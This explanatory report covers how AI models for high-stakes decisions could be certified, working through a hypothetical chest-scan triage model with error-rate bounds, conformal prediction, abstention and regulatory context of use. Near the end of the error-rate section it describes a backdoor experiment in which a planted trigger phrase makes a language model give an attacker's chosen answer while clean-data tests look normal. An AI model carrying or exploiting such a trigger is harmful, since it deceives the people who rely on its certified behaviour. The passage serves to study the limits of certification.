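# Certifying AI models for high-stakes decisions: confidence levels, data coverage and the people who sign

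## What an AI model certificate would have to say

An AI model certificate is a signed statement that a named version of a model meets stated criteria for a stated use. It includes the supporting evidence, the statement's limits and the period for which it holds. People who depend on a model they did not build, such as doctors or lenders, could use one to judge how far to trust the model's answers. No agreed form exists. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy and how they manage risk, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify what form that evidence must take.

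A hypothetical hospital makes about 200 chest scans a day, and its radiologists read them in order of arrival. About ten show something urgent, such as a collapsed lung or a clot in the lung's arteries. A company offers the hospital a model that checks each new scan and moves the urgent ones to the front of the queue. If the model flags a harmless scan, a radiologist loses a few minutes, but if it misses an urgent one, the patient waits longer than before because the flagged scans now go first. The hospital must decide whether to rely on the model, and it has neither the data nor the staff for a large test of its own.

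### Six lines to fill in

A certificate that could support that decision needs at least six entries.

| Line | What the certifier enters |
|---|---|
| Claim | What this version of the model does, for whom, and how often it may fail |
| Data and questions covered | The patients, scanners and findings for which the claim holds |
| Evidence | The tests behind the claim, who ran them, and where the records are |
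| Confidence | How sure the certifier is, and in which sense of the word |
| Period of validity | The dates, and the changes that end it early |
| Signatory | Who answers for the statement |

Annex XII of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) already sets the minimum content of a related document, the certificate that a notified body issues for a medical device. Notified bodies are outside organisations that governments designate to assess products. The certificate must identify the device, state the dates of issue and expiry, the tests performed, the body's conclusions and any limits on validity, and carry a legally binding signature. These requirements cover most of the six lines, but none of the annex's fifteen items is an error rate, a confidence level or a description of the patients whose data were used in the tests. A hospital can therefore learn from the certificate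 that an accountable body found the device acceptable, but not how many urgent scans the device will miss.

Somebody has to choose the miss rate that the certificate permits. At ten urgent scans a day, a limit of 2% allows about 73 misses a year, and 5% allows about 180. Statistics can show whether the model stays under a limit, but not which limit is tolerable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, a certificate's value depends on a legitimate process for setting the limit beforehand. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects any universal accuracy threshold. It instead requires the assessor to justify the evidence they ask for, based on how severe the errors are, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the alternatives are, which for the hospital means the existing queue.

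*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) proposes a more detailed template, modelled on the calibration certificate that accompanies a measuring instrument. The certificate would name the model, the dataset and the test sample, then give a score, its 95% interval, the method and settings that produced both, a recalibrate-by date and a signature. In the paper's worked example, which uses simulated checks of an AI agent's actions, the score is 0.808, the interval runs from 0.768 to 0.847, and the certificate needs renewal after ninety days. A buyer who requires a score of 0.75 can accept this result because the whole interval lies above that threshold, but one who requires 0.80 should refer the decision to someone more senior because the true score may lie on either side.

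The certificate should state how the interval was calculated, because the method can change the verdict. When Sokolov and colleagues recomputed the interval assuming that errors in the two checks were unrelated, it narrowed to between 0.773 and 0.843. If the requirement is 0.77, the model passes under this simpler calculation, but the fuller one gives no decision.

Their score is less useful to the hospital. It combines accuracy, explainability and robustness into one number, which depends heavily on how they are combined. On a standard set of German credit records, the same logistic regression model scored 0.631 with an ordinary average and 0.535 with a geometric one. If the pass mark were 0.60, the model would clearly pass with the ordinary average and clearly fail with the geometric one, even allowing for the uncertainty intervals. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial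 Intelligence Regulation* objects to such averaging in principle, because strength on one dimension can hide a serious weakness on another. The score also can't be converted into a number of missed scans. For a high-stakes use, it seems better for the certificate to make a claim about one named kind of failure.

A certificate's period of validity should depend on more than a date. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that ties each piece of evidence to an exact configuration (model, prompts, tools, data sources, monitoring) and lists the changes that call for reassessment. In the hospital, that list would include a new scanner or an adjusted alarm threshold. DO-330, aviation's standard for qualifying software tools, goes further, because a relevant change ends the approval unless the applicant shows that it still holds. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) contrasts this with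 AI governance documents, where validity is implicitly permanent by default.

A signature on a certificate matters only to the extent that someone can be held responsible for it. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the international rules for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. An authorised person must sign, and the body must be legally accountable and have insurance or an equivalent. But the required cover is for breaches of organisational duties and excludes product liability, so a patient harmed by a missed scan would probably have to seek compensation from someone else.

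### Three meanings of "confidence"

Three unrelated quantities share this name, and any of them could appear in the company's brochure as a reassuring figure or grade.

A statistical confidence level describes how reliably the method behind a bound gives a correct one. If the brochure states "95% confidence that the model misses no more than 8% of urgent scans," the method would give a correct bound at least 95% of the time if the certifier repeated the test many times on fresh samples. A hurried buyer who thinks the 95% means that the model catches 95 urgent scans in 100 will expect about 180 misses a year, when the statement allows for 290. A higher confidence level also doesn't mean a better model. From the same test, the company could have printed "99% confidence" with a looser limit of 10%.

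An assurance level grades how deeply an assurer looked and how far others can rely on the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for audits of leading AI companies, from "limited" to "very high", and attaches no probability to any of them. It also notes that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Suppose the hospital compares two models, one with a moderate-assurance report showing a 6% miss rate and the other with a limited-assurance report showing 2%. If the hospital treats the assurance level as a measure of quality, it will choose the first model, which on the evidence so far misses three times as many urgent scans. It would do better to ask for a closer examination of the second model's miss rate.

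The model's own confidence score is the number it attaches to a single answer, for example "not urgent, 97%". This score may not match how often such answers are right. If one in ten scans with that score turns out to be urgent, a radiologist who leaves them until the next morning runs more than three times the risk the score implies.

Certifiers can also mistake a model's confidence for reliability. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes how the developers of a system that reads emotions from faces assessed it against a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. Test accuracy was 68.19%, above the required 60%. The developers also cited a rise in the model's confidence from 27% to 78.7% as evidence of reliability, saying it showed more decisive classification. But if that figure is an average over the same test images, the improved model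 is overconfident by more than ten percentage points.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes a format that separates these quantities. The certificate states a statistical confidence and has a separate field for calibration, meaning how well the model's own signal of competence matches its performance. Another field prescribes whether to accept the prediction, abstain, defer or fall back on another procedure. When the conditions for validity fail, the certificate must prescribe something other than accepting the prediction. In the hospital, that could mean returning the scan to the ordinary queue with a note that the model gave no answer.

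### What a certificate can be about

ISO (2020), the international standards organisation, allows for certificates about products, processes, services, systems, data, claims, persons and organisations, among other things. Five objects matter for the hospital, and the company's sales staff could truthfully call any of them "certified":

- a model version, the fixed set of numbers that training produced;
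- a use of it, such as sorting scans of adults in the emergency department;
- a product, meaning the model together with its alarm threshold, its viewing software and its link to the hospital's archive;
- the company's procedures for developing and monitoring its models;
- a person, such as the specialist who judged the test results.

A model certificate is most likely to be confused with a certificate for the company's procedures, because the latter already exists. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, the policies and routines an organisation uses to identify and treat risks from AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the case of TechMed, a medical AI company that holds this certificate. The certificate is evidence of a documented and audited process, but it does not establish that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, and TechMed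 still needs a notified body for its scanning product. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) likewise finds that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. NABCB's checklist includes rules to prevent this confusion. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and the company may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging.

Conclusions do not carry over between the other objects either. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an auditor can be right about what they examined but wrong about the risk. The auditor may examine the company's safest system and not a riskier one. Someone may change a filter, a data source or a threshold around the model without changing the model itself. Parts that are safe alone may be unsafe in combination. In the hospital, a technician could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms,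 which could increase the number of missed scans even though the certified model version has not changed.

A change of use can do the same damage. A version that sorts emergency scans well may do badly on scans of children, whose chests look different and who may not have been included in the test. Certified assessors have shown general competence, which is some reason to trust their findings but cannot replace those findings. Yogasai Gazula of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that sells certification, warns in *Demystifying the AI Assurance Landscape* that focusing on a single area can give an organisation a false sense of security.

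Conversely, excellent test results for one model version are weak evidence that the company protects its systems from tampering or would tell its customers about a fault it discovered later.

### Testing, validation, audit, certification, accreditation

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" so interchangeably that the words may lose their meaning. ISO's vocabulary helps clarify most of them.

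- Testing is the measurement of some characteristic by a set procedure, for example running 2,000 past scans through the model and counting the misses.
- Validation is testing, by people independent of the developers, of whether a model suits its intended use; ISO's definition also turns on intended use but leaves out the independence.
- An audit is the gathering and objective judging of information to determine how far something meets requirements fixed beforehand.
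- Certification is a third party's formal statement that someone has demonstrated that those requirements are met.
- Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to certify others.

Certification has to come from a third party, which ISO defines as someone independent of the provider and with no interest as a user. The hospital's own tests of the chest-scan model would therefore not count as certification, however good they were. When a provider vouches for its own system, ISO calls it a "declaration", which is the correct term for the emotion-recognition "self-certification". Assurance is the broader work of gathering and judging evidence so that others can rely on a claim. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, places assurance a layer above testing, with an independent practitioner weighing the test evidence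 and issuing an opinion. ISO cautions that a statement of conformity does not in itself provide a legal guarantee.

Views differ on which part of the certificate should matter most. Sokolov and colleagues emphasise measurement with a stated uncertainty, as does *Bounding the Black Box*. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* gives more attention to the range of cases a model can handle. Banks approve each use of a model and keep independent staff to challenge it, while *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* favours a reasoned case for each consequential claim. Brundage and colleagues would audit the company. Others focus on who signs the certificate. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the CDEI, a British government unit, suggested certifying assurance firms and the people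 who work in them, and some legislators now want to license outside assessors.

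## Certifying a measured error rate with a stated confidence

The claim and confidence lines of the certificate should give an upper limit on the failure rate and the confidence level of the method used to calculate it. The measured failure rate is not enough because it describes only the cases in the test, and the buyer cares about future cases.

Say the company tested its chest-scan model on 3,000 urgent scans and the model missed 12. The measured miss rate is 0.4%, but the model might have missed 8 or 18 in another 3,000 scans. Under the rule in *Bounding the Black Box*, a model therefore passes only if the upper limit on its miss rate, rather than the measured rate, stays within what the authority permits.

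### From a count of misses to an upper limit

The arithmetic is easiest when the model misses nothing. If its true miss rate is p, it catches any one urgent scan with probability 1 − p, and n independent scans in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The certifier looks for the miss rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model misses nothing in n scans, the certifier can state with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of a run with no misses would be less than 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. At 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, 300 scans without a miss support a limit of about 1%. A limit of 2% takes 149 scans, and one of 0.1% takes 2,995. A limit of one in a billion would take about three billion cases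 without a miss, so very rare failures call for another kind of argument.

Most tests turn up some misses, and then the certifier asks how likely it was to see so few. With a miss rate of p, the chance of k misses or fewer among n scans is

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i scans the model misses. The certifier raises p until this sum has fallen to 0.05. Statisticians call the result the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound, and for k = 0 it reduces to the earlier formula. For 12 misses among 3,000 it comes to 0.65%. At that rate one would expect 19 or 20 misses, and a test would show 12 or fewer about one time in twenty. With some 3,650 urgent scans a year, the hospital should allow for an average of up to 24 misses a year, where the measured rate suggests 15.

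The size of the test matters a good deal, even if the measured rate stays at 0.4%:

| Urgent scans tested | Missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 1.88% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.91% |
| 3,000 | 12 | 0.65% |
| 30,000 | 120 | 0.47% |

Only one scan in twenty is urgent, so finding 3,000 urgent ones means sorting through about 60,000 scans, or 300 days of this hospital's work.

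A certifier can learn more from each test case by making stronger assumptions. *Bounding the Black Box* relies on RoMA, a method that takes one input, adds small random disturbances such as sensor noise, and records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer. If those values follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the certifier can calculate how often they would cross the failure line, even if none did in the test. On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact count, the estimates took under 16 minutes and came within 1% of the exact results, which took hours. But when researchers fed language models sentences with random typing errors, the values often failed the check for normality. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures, but without normality the method has no formal guarantee.

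A more basic reason for the hospital to be cautious is that the method's estimate for a whole category of cases leaves out urgent scans that the model misses from the outset. The method starts from inputs that the model already classifies correctly and measures how often a disturbance changes the answer. The paper also gives no measured results for its main example, an automatic braking system with a target of one failure in a billion. That target looks out of reach, because the paper bounds its sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 2 × 10^18 samples to bring the margin down to one in a billion.

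### What the 95% means, and how to spoil it

The 95% describes the method, not the probability that this model's miss rate is below 0.65%. Calculating that probability requires stating how plausible each miss rate was before the test. Someone who treated all rates as equally plausible would get almost the same limit, but someone who knew that the company's previous version missed 2% could reasonably be less sure that the rate is below 0.65%.

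The limit also does not cap the number of misses in any one year. If the true rate were exactly 0.65%, about one year in eight would have 30 or more misses.

Counting related test cases as independent makes the limit too low. Suppose the 3,000 urgent scans came from 1,000 patients with three scans each, taken hours apart and nearly identical, so that the model catches all three or misses all three. The test then has only 1,000 independent cases, with 4 misses, and the correct limit is 0.91%. A tester makes the same mistake with a language model by asking 100 questions ten times each and counting 1,000 cases.

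Repeating the test with new versions until one passes undermines the stated confidence. A model that misses 1% of urgent scans has a 5% chance of catching all 299 in a test. If a company tests twenty such versions, each on its own 299 urgent scans, there is a 64% chance that at least one will miss none, and the company can then certify that version as missing "at most 1%, with 95% confidence". Tuning on the test set has a similar effect and is harder to spot. Each time developers look at the misses and adjust the model, the result depends a little more on how well the model fits those particular scans. Developers can avoid both problems by freezing the model before testing and using the test set only once.

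Errors in the reference answers can also make the upper limit too low. If the radiologists who labelled the scans overlooked ten urgent ones that the model also missed, the real count is 22 misses among 3,010 urgent scans, and the limit rises from 0.65% to 1.04%.

A certificate that makes several claims needs a stricter standard for each. If three limits each hold with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold may be only 85%. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* therefore divides the permitted 5% chance of being wrong among the claims. For the hospital, an equal three-way split would raise the limit on the miss rate from 0.65% to 0.73%.

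Complicated scores have no simple formula for a confidence interval, and a method that claims 95% confidence may produce intervals that contain the true score more or less often than that. Sokolov and colleagues checked their method, a paired bootstrap, on simulated data where they knew the true score. The method redraws the test cases at random, with repeats, 2,000 times and recomputes all the component measures on each redrawn set. Across nine settings with 1,000 simulated tests in each, their intervals contained the true score between 94.1% and 97.1% of the time. Intervals that treated the components as unrelated contained it between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time. A certifier who uses a new method should have to show a check of this kind.

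For the chest-scan model, two lines of the certificate could now read:

- **Claim:** this version, at its factory-set alarm threshold, misses at most 0.65% of urgent scans.
- **Confidence:** 95%, one-sided exact binomial limit, from 12 misses among 3,000 urgent scans, one scan per patient, on a test set that the certifier opened once, after the company had frozen the version.

### What official guidance asks for

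Official guidance covers parts of this, mostly as voluntary advice for language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observes that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars. In January 2026 it released a draft guide for comment, which it introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising a result beyond what the test covered.

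*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), separates two quantities that testers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalised accuracy is wider because the tester might have drawn other questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence leaves open which is better in general. A certificate needs the generalised figure because the hospital will use the model on patients who were not in the test.

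NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, explains that the usual calculation, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy. Keller and colleagues get narrower intervals from a statistical model that estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty together, which they tried on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The added precision comes from extra assumptions, and a tester can check some of them against the data. For a certificate that a seller pays for and a buyer has to trust, the plainer method may be the better choice despite its wider interval, because it makes fewer assumptions that either side could dispute.

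In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, published guidance for outside testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a power analysis, which calculates beforehand how many test items are needed to detect a difference that matters. It also advises testers to compare automated grading with human judgement on a representative sample, and to keep questions or answers private, because a model that saw them in training may score higher than it would on new ones. NIST began a programme the same month that partly addresses this problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes independent evaluations on blind datasets, which developers do not see.

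The network's document does not cover how to interpret results. It can help a certifier design a sound test, but the certifier still has to decide how to turn the result into a limit.

### Conformal prediction: setting the error first

So far, the certifier has taken the alarm threshold as given and measured how often the model failed. In conformal prediction, the certifier instead chooses the permitted error rate and derives the threshold from labelled cases. The steps below use a 5% target and 999 cases.

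1. Fix the model and choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. An urgent scan that the model rated 90% likely to be urgent scores 0.10.
2. Compute this score for 999 labelled scans that played no part in training, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 950th smallest, because 95% of 999 + 1 is 950. Suppose it is 0.70.
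4. For each new scan, keep every answer that would score 0.70 or less, which here means every answer the model rates at 30% or more. A scan that the model rates 90% urgent gets the single answer "urgent". One that it rates 45% urgent gets both answers, and a radiologist has to decide.

If the new scan is exchangeable with the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it falls among the lowest 950 is therefore at least 95% (ties can only raise it), and whenever it does, the correct answer is in the set. This proof doesn't depend on the model being good, but with a poor model, more scans get both answers and the radiologists save less time.

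The 95% guarantee is an average over all scans, which is dangerous for the hospital because only 5% of its scans are urgent. A model that always answered "not urgent" would be right for 95% of scans and satisfy the guarantee while missing every urgent patient. The certifier can avoid this by calibrating on 999 urgent scans alone, so that the guarantee limits misses to 5% of urgent scans.

The 5% limit is still an average over urgent patients. If one urgent scan in ten comes from a child, the model could miss 3% of the adults and 23% of the children and still meet the limit. Setting separate limits for each group requires enough cases from each. The method gives no guarantee for an individual patient, and someone with an unusual chest may face a risk of a miss far higher than 5%.

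The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that the certifier might have drawn. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too lax, and the error stays above 5% for as long as the hospital uses that threshold. With 999 cases, the certifier can be 95% confident that the long-run error is at most 6.2%. With 99 cases, the conformal guarantee is still 5%, but the corresponding limit is 9.0%. A certificate should state the 6.2% or the 9.0%, because the hospital uses only one of the models that calibration could have produced.

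### Calibrated scores and the right to abstain

The model's confidence score can become useful evidence once somebody has checked it by collecting the scans that received a similar score and counting how often the answer was right. If the score proves overconfident, the certifier can correct it with a method such as isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the frequency observed among similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower frequency. A calibrated score can still be useless, though. In this hospital, where 5% of scans are urgent, a model that gives every scan a 5% chance of being urgent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which scans are urgent.

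Calibration also tends to fail when an input is degraded. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* describes systems that combine two sources of information, for example the text of a Reddit post and data about its author. When the researchers degraded the text, weighting each source by its confidence gave an error of 0.45, no better than a plain average, because predictions from the damaged source still had high confidence scores despite being wrong. When the weights also reflected how far each source had drifted from its calibration data, the error fell to 0.31.

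With a checked score, the model can abstain on some cases. The certifier sets a cut-off, passes every case that scores below it to a person, and certifies the error rate among the cases the model answers. For example, if the model abstains on 300 of the 3,000 urgent test scans and misses 4 of the other 2,700, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate among answered urgent scans is 0.34%, about half the earlier figure.

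This holds only if the developers choose the cut-off before the test. If they try twenty cut-offs on the test set and keep the best one, they have to divide the permitted 5% by twenty, and the same 4 misses then support only a limit of 0.50%. They can avoid the division by fixing the order of the cut-offs in advance, starting with the most cautious and testing less cautious ones until one fails.

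The certificate must also state how often the model abstains, because a model can meet an error limit by answering only the easiest cases. In this example, the model abstains on one urgent scan a day. If those scans go back to the ordinary queue, they wait behind the flagged ones, and the effect on the patient is much the same as a miss.

Some abstention results come without a certified limit. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, a model predicted which Telegram messages people would forward widely. Its error fell from 0.29 to 0.23 when it answered only for the 70% of messages with the lowest estimated risk, and to 0.19 when it answered only for the lowest-risk 50%. These improvements were measured on one stream of messages and don't give a buyer an upper limit on future errors.

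### A test of abstention on 21,574 kidneys

Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to candidates in a fixed order, and the organ deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They can place a difficult kidney faster by leaving the order, but then they pass over candidates with higher priority. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends whether to follow the order or leave it, and abstains when it has too little evidence.

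The system estimates the probability p that one of the first 100 candidates on the list will accept the kidney. Offering a kidney in the ordinary order risks losing it, with an expected harm of 1 − p. Offering it out of order risks unnecessary unfairness, which the researchers considered half as harmful, so the expected harm is 0.5p. The two are equal at p = 2/3. Two interpretable models, a decision tree and a set of 80 rules, sort kidneys into types. The researchers used 21,573 validation kidneys to compute a 99% confidence interval for p for each type. If the whole interval is above 2/3, the model "certifies" the ordinary order. If it is entirely below, the model certifies offering the kidney out of order. Otherwise, the model abstains. When both models abstain or contradict each other, the system defers the decision.

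The system resolved 93.5% of a further 21,574 kidneys from 2016–2019 and 2023–2025 and deferred the other 6.5%. For comparison, Pollack and colleagues ran XGBoost, a more powerful model whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

| Who certified the decision | Kidneys | System's accuracy | XGBoost's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Decision tree only | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
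| Rule set only | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 1,393 | deferred | 70.4% |

A certified decision in this study could thus be wrong more than 40% of the time. This is possible because the interval concerns the average acceptance rate for a type of kidney. If that rate is surely above two thirds, the ordinary order is the better choice, though up to a third of those kidneys may still not be accepted early. A hospital that read "certified at 99%" as a statement about errors would be badly misled. The test results do support a proper error limit where both models agreed, which is at most about 15.6% with 95% confidence, or slightly more after accounting for pairs of kidneys from the same donor.

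XGBoost did better on the deferred kidneys than on those that only one model had certified, so the abstentions did not single out the hardest cases either. A stricter system would have deferred the single-model cases too, raising the share for human review to about 21%. The study did not test how well people would have handled the deferred cases, because it used XGBoost in place of human reviewers.

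"Accuracy" here also means agreement with what happened in the past, when doctors may have refused good organs. The system flagged 1,920 of the 2,738 better-quality discarded kidneys for faster placement. Pollack and colleagues then had an AI agent compare the 113 certified rules with medical literature. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and reversing 8, mostly because recent studies are more favourable to kidneys with acute injury than past practice was. The confidence intervals could not have shown which rules to question, because they measure how firmly the data support a pattern, not whether following it is wise.

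### Certificates that software can read

Several proposals from 2026 would put these numbers into a file that a hospital's or an insurer's software can check. The "uncertainty certificate" of Sokolov and colleagues also records the random seed, so that another party can repeat the calculation. Besides pass and fail, it allows the verdict "undecided" when the interval contains the required score, so that the certifier doesn't have to claim more than the test showed.

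The "resilience certificate" in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* is stricter. It is valid only if the model's predictions reach the promised coverage and its explanations are both faithful to what the model computed and stable under small changes. The hospital may not need all of this to sort scans, and each added condition uses up part of the permitted 5%.

*GenOS* (2026) proposes a certificate for replacing one part of an AI system that writes code, such as a prompt or a tool. The certificate lists an upper limit on the mismatch that each layer of the system may introduce, and one joint probability that any of the statistical claims is wrong. It also records the justification for each safety check, and the certifier can mark a check as unsupported. That option seems worth copying, because a buyer might assume that a check with a blank field is justified.

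*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes turning the certificate into a digital licence. Hospitals, ports and insurers could query it to learn whether a system may run and under what conditions, such as a mandatory human veto. A cryptographic signature would tie the certificate to its evidence, so nobody could change the 0.65% to 0.5% undetected, but the signature couldn't show that the 3,000 scans were the right ones to test.

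### The assumption underneath

Every limit in this section assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping test cases with future cases would not change the statistics. The binomial limits also require independent cases. The surest way to meet both conditions is to draw test cases at random from the cases the model will face, including the blurred and awkward ones. If the company's 3,000 scans came from other hospitals, the formula would still give 0.65%, but that limit would apply only to those hospitals' patients.

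This hospital can run a small local test. In fifteen days it sees about 150 urgent scans, which its radiologists read anyway. If the model runs silently in the background and catches all of them, the result supports an upper limit of 2% on its miss rate at 95% confidence, without any assumption that other hospitals resemble this one. That limit is looser than the company's 0.65%, but it is probably better founded for this hospital. It holds only while the kinds of cases stay the same. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* reports that conformal sets with a 90% target covered 93% of Telegram messages in January 2026 but 82% by May, as the news changed.

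Exchangeability can also fail because someone deliberately breaks it. In the same work, the researchers adapted a small language model to predict which messages people would forward, and planted a rare trigger phrase in some of the training examples. On clean test data, coverage stayed between 88% and 90%, the same as for an untampered model. Once the phrase appeared in 20% of the examples from one class, adding it to a new message produced the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time. The researchers prove that no certificate based only on a model's predictions for clean test cases can detect every such flaw, so they recommend also examining how the model reaches its answers. In this experiment, that examination also used clean inputs and did not find the trigger. The 0.65% limit on the hospital's certificate therefore applies only if nobody has tampered with the scans or the training data.

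## Certifying which data and questions a model covers

The company's 0.65% limit holds for the mix of scans in its test, and another hospital may have a different mix. Suppose the model misses 0.3% of urgent scans from fixed scanners and 2% of those from portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move. Portable machines took 5% of the urgent scans in the test, so the average miss rate was about 0.4%. A hospital with a large intensive care unit might take 40% of its urgent scans with portable machines. Its average miss rate would be almost 1%, well above the certified limit, even though the model is the same and the limit was calculated correctly.

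The certificate therefore has to describe the cases behind its error rate. The company has a motive to describe them narrowly, because excluding portable machines would exclude the sickest patients and so improve the limit. Buyers also need to know what share of their own cases the certificate covers. If two of this hospital's ten urgent scans a day fall outside it, the limit doesn't apply to about 730 urgent scans a year.

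### Writing a context of use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published a procedure for writing such a description. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) concerns AI models that produce evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. The procedure has seven steps, and the first three fix what the model is for:

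1. State the question of interest, meaning the decision or concern that the model addresses.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, how people will use its output, and what other evidence they will consider.
3. Rate the model risk. This combines the model's influence, or how much its output weighs against the other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision.

In the remaining steps, the company plans its tests, runs them, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and decides with FDA whether the model is adequate for that context. Higher model risk calls for stricter tests.

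The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model decides which trial participants may go home after a dose. Drug B comes in vials, and a model uses images to check that every vial holds the right volume. The last column of the table applies the same scheme to the chest-scan model.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Chest scans |
|---|---|---|---|
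| Question of interest | Who needs no overnight monitoring? | Do the vials hold the right volume? | Which scans should a radiologist read first? |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch | None until a radiologist opens the scan |
| Model influence | High | Low | High |
| Consequence of an error | High | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium | High |

FDA rates the consequence of an error regardless of how people use the model, so a safeguard can lower only the model's influence. For example, the hospital could have a radiologist glance at every unflagged scan within an hour. A missed clot would be just as dangerous, but the model's output alone would no longer determine how long the patient waits, and the risk might fall to medium. FDA lists this kind of change among the remedies for a model whose tests fall short. The company can also test more rigorously,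 add training data, add controls, change its modelling approach, or narrow the context of use.

When a person works with the model, FDA wants the company to test the two together. The hospital's radiologists may start to read unflagged scans more slowly once they learn that these are rarely urgent, and a test of the model alone could not detect that change.

The document is only a recommendation. FDA issued it as a draft in January 2025 and seems not to have finalized it, since the agency's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still called it a draft in mid-2026. It doesn't cover medical devices such as the chest-scan model, for which FDA has separate guidance, although the agency notes that the recommendations may be relevant to all medical products. The first three steps come from an engineering standard for simulations of medical devices.

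Regulators have already agreed a context of use for at least one AI tool. AIM-NASH, made by PathAI, grades fat, inflammation, swollen cells ("ballooning") and scarring in images of liver biopsies from patients with MASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease. Drug trials use such grades to select patients and to judge whether a drug worked, but pathologists often disagree about them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the tool in early 2025, in what it calls its first such opinion on an AI-based method. FDA (2025) announced in December that it had qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI tool for drug development.

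PathAI proposed AIM-NASH as a tool that "aids the pathologist" in trials, for patients at every stage of scarring. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) is more specific about how people must use it. In phase 2 and phase 3 trials, a single central pathologist confirms that the sample is good enough to score, then accepts or rejects each of AIM-NASH's grades. The slides must come from one scanner model, the Aperio AT2, and the opinion covers only the version that PathAI had locked. This context of use excludes diagnosing a hospital's own patients and running trials with a different scanner.

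The evidence matches that use fairly well. PathAI compared the tool's grades, and those of individual pathologists, with grades set by two experts, with a third settling disagreements. For fat and scarring, the tool was not worse than the individual pathologists by more than a margin set beforehand. It outperformed them on inflammation and ballooning, the features pathologists disagree on most.

If a context of use relies on human review, its reliability depends on the quality of that review. Under PathAI's proposed procedure, the pathologist accepts a grade that is within one point of their own, and a two-point difference sends the slide to a second pathologist. Ballooning is graded only from 0 to 2, so the tool can be wrong by half the scale and its grade will still be accepted. EMA reports that rejections have been negligible so far, which could mean that the grades are good or that the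 rule is lax. It advised drug companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes if they use the tool's grades for the rejected slides.

EMA also listed conditions that were not covered during the tool's development, including unfamiliar stains and biopsies broken into many fragments. It considered these gaps fairly unimportant because a qualified pathologist always takes part. The hospital's certifier can't make the same argument, because nobody looks at a chest scan before the model places it in the queue.

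### Counting combinations

Once the context of use lists the conditions, the certifier has to check that the test contains them. Suppose the company wants one certificate for four types of scanner, three age bands and five hospitals. Five well-chosen scans could include each scanner type, age band and hospital at least once. But a model that works on scans from the oldest scanner and on scans of elderly patients may still fail when the two are combined.

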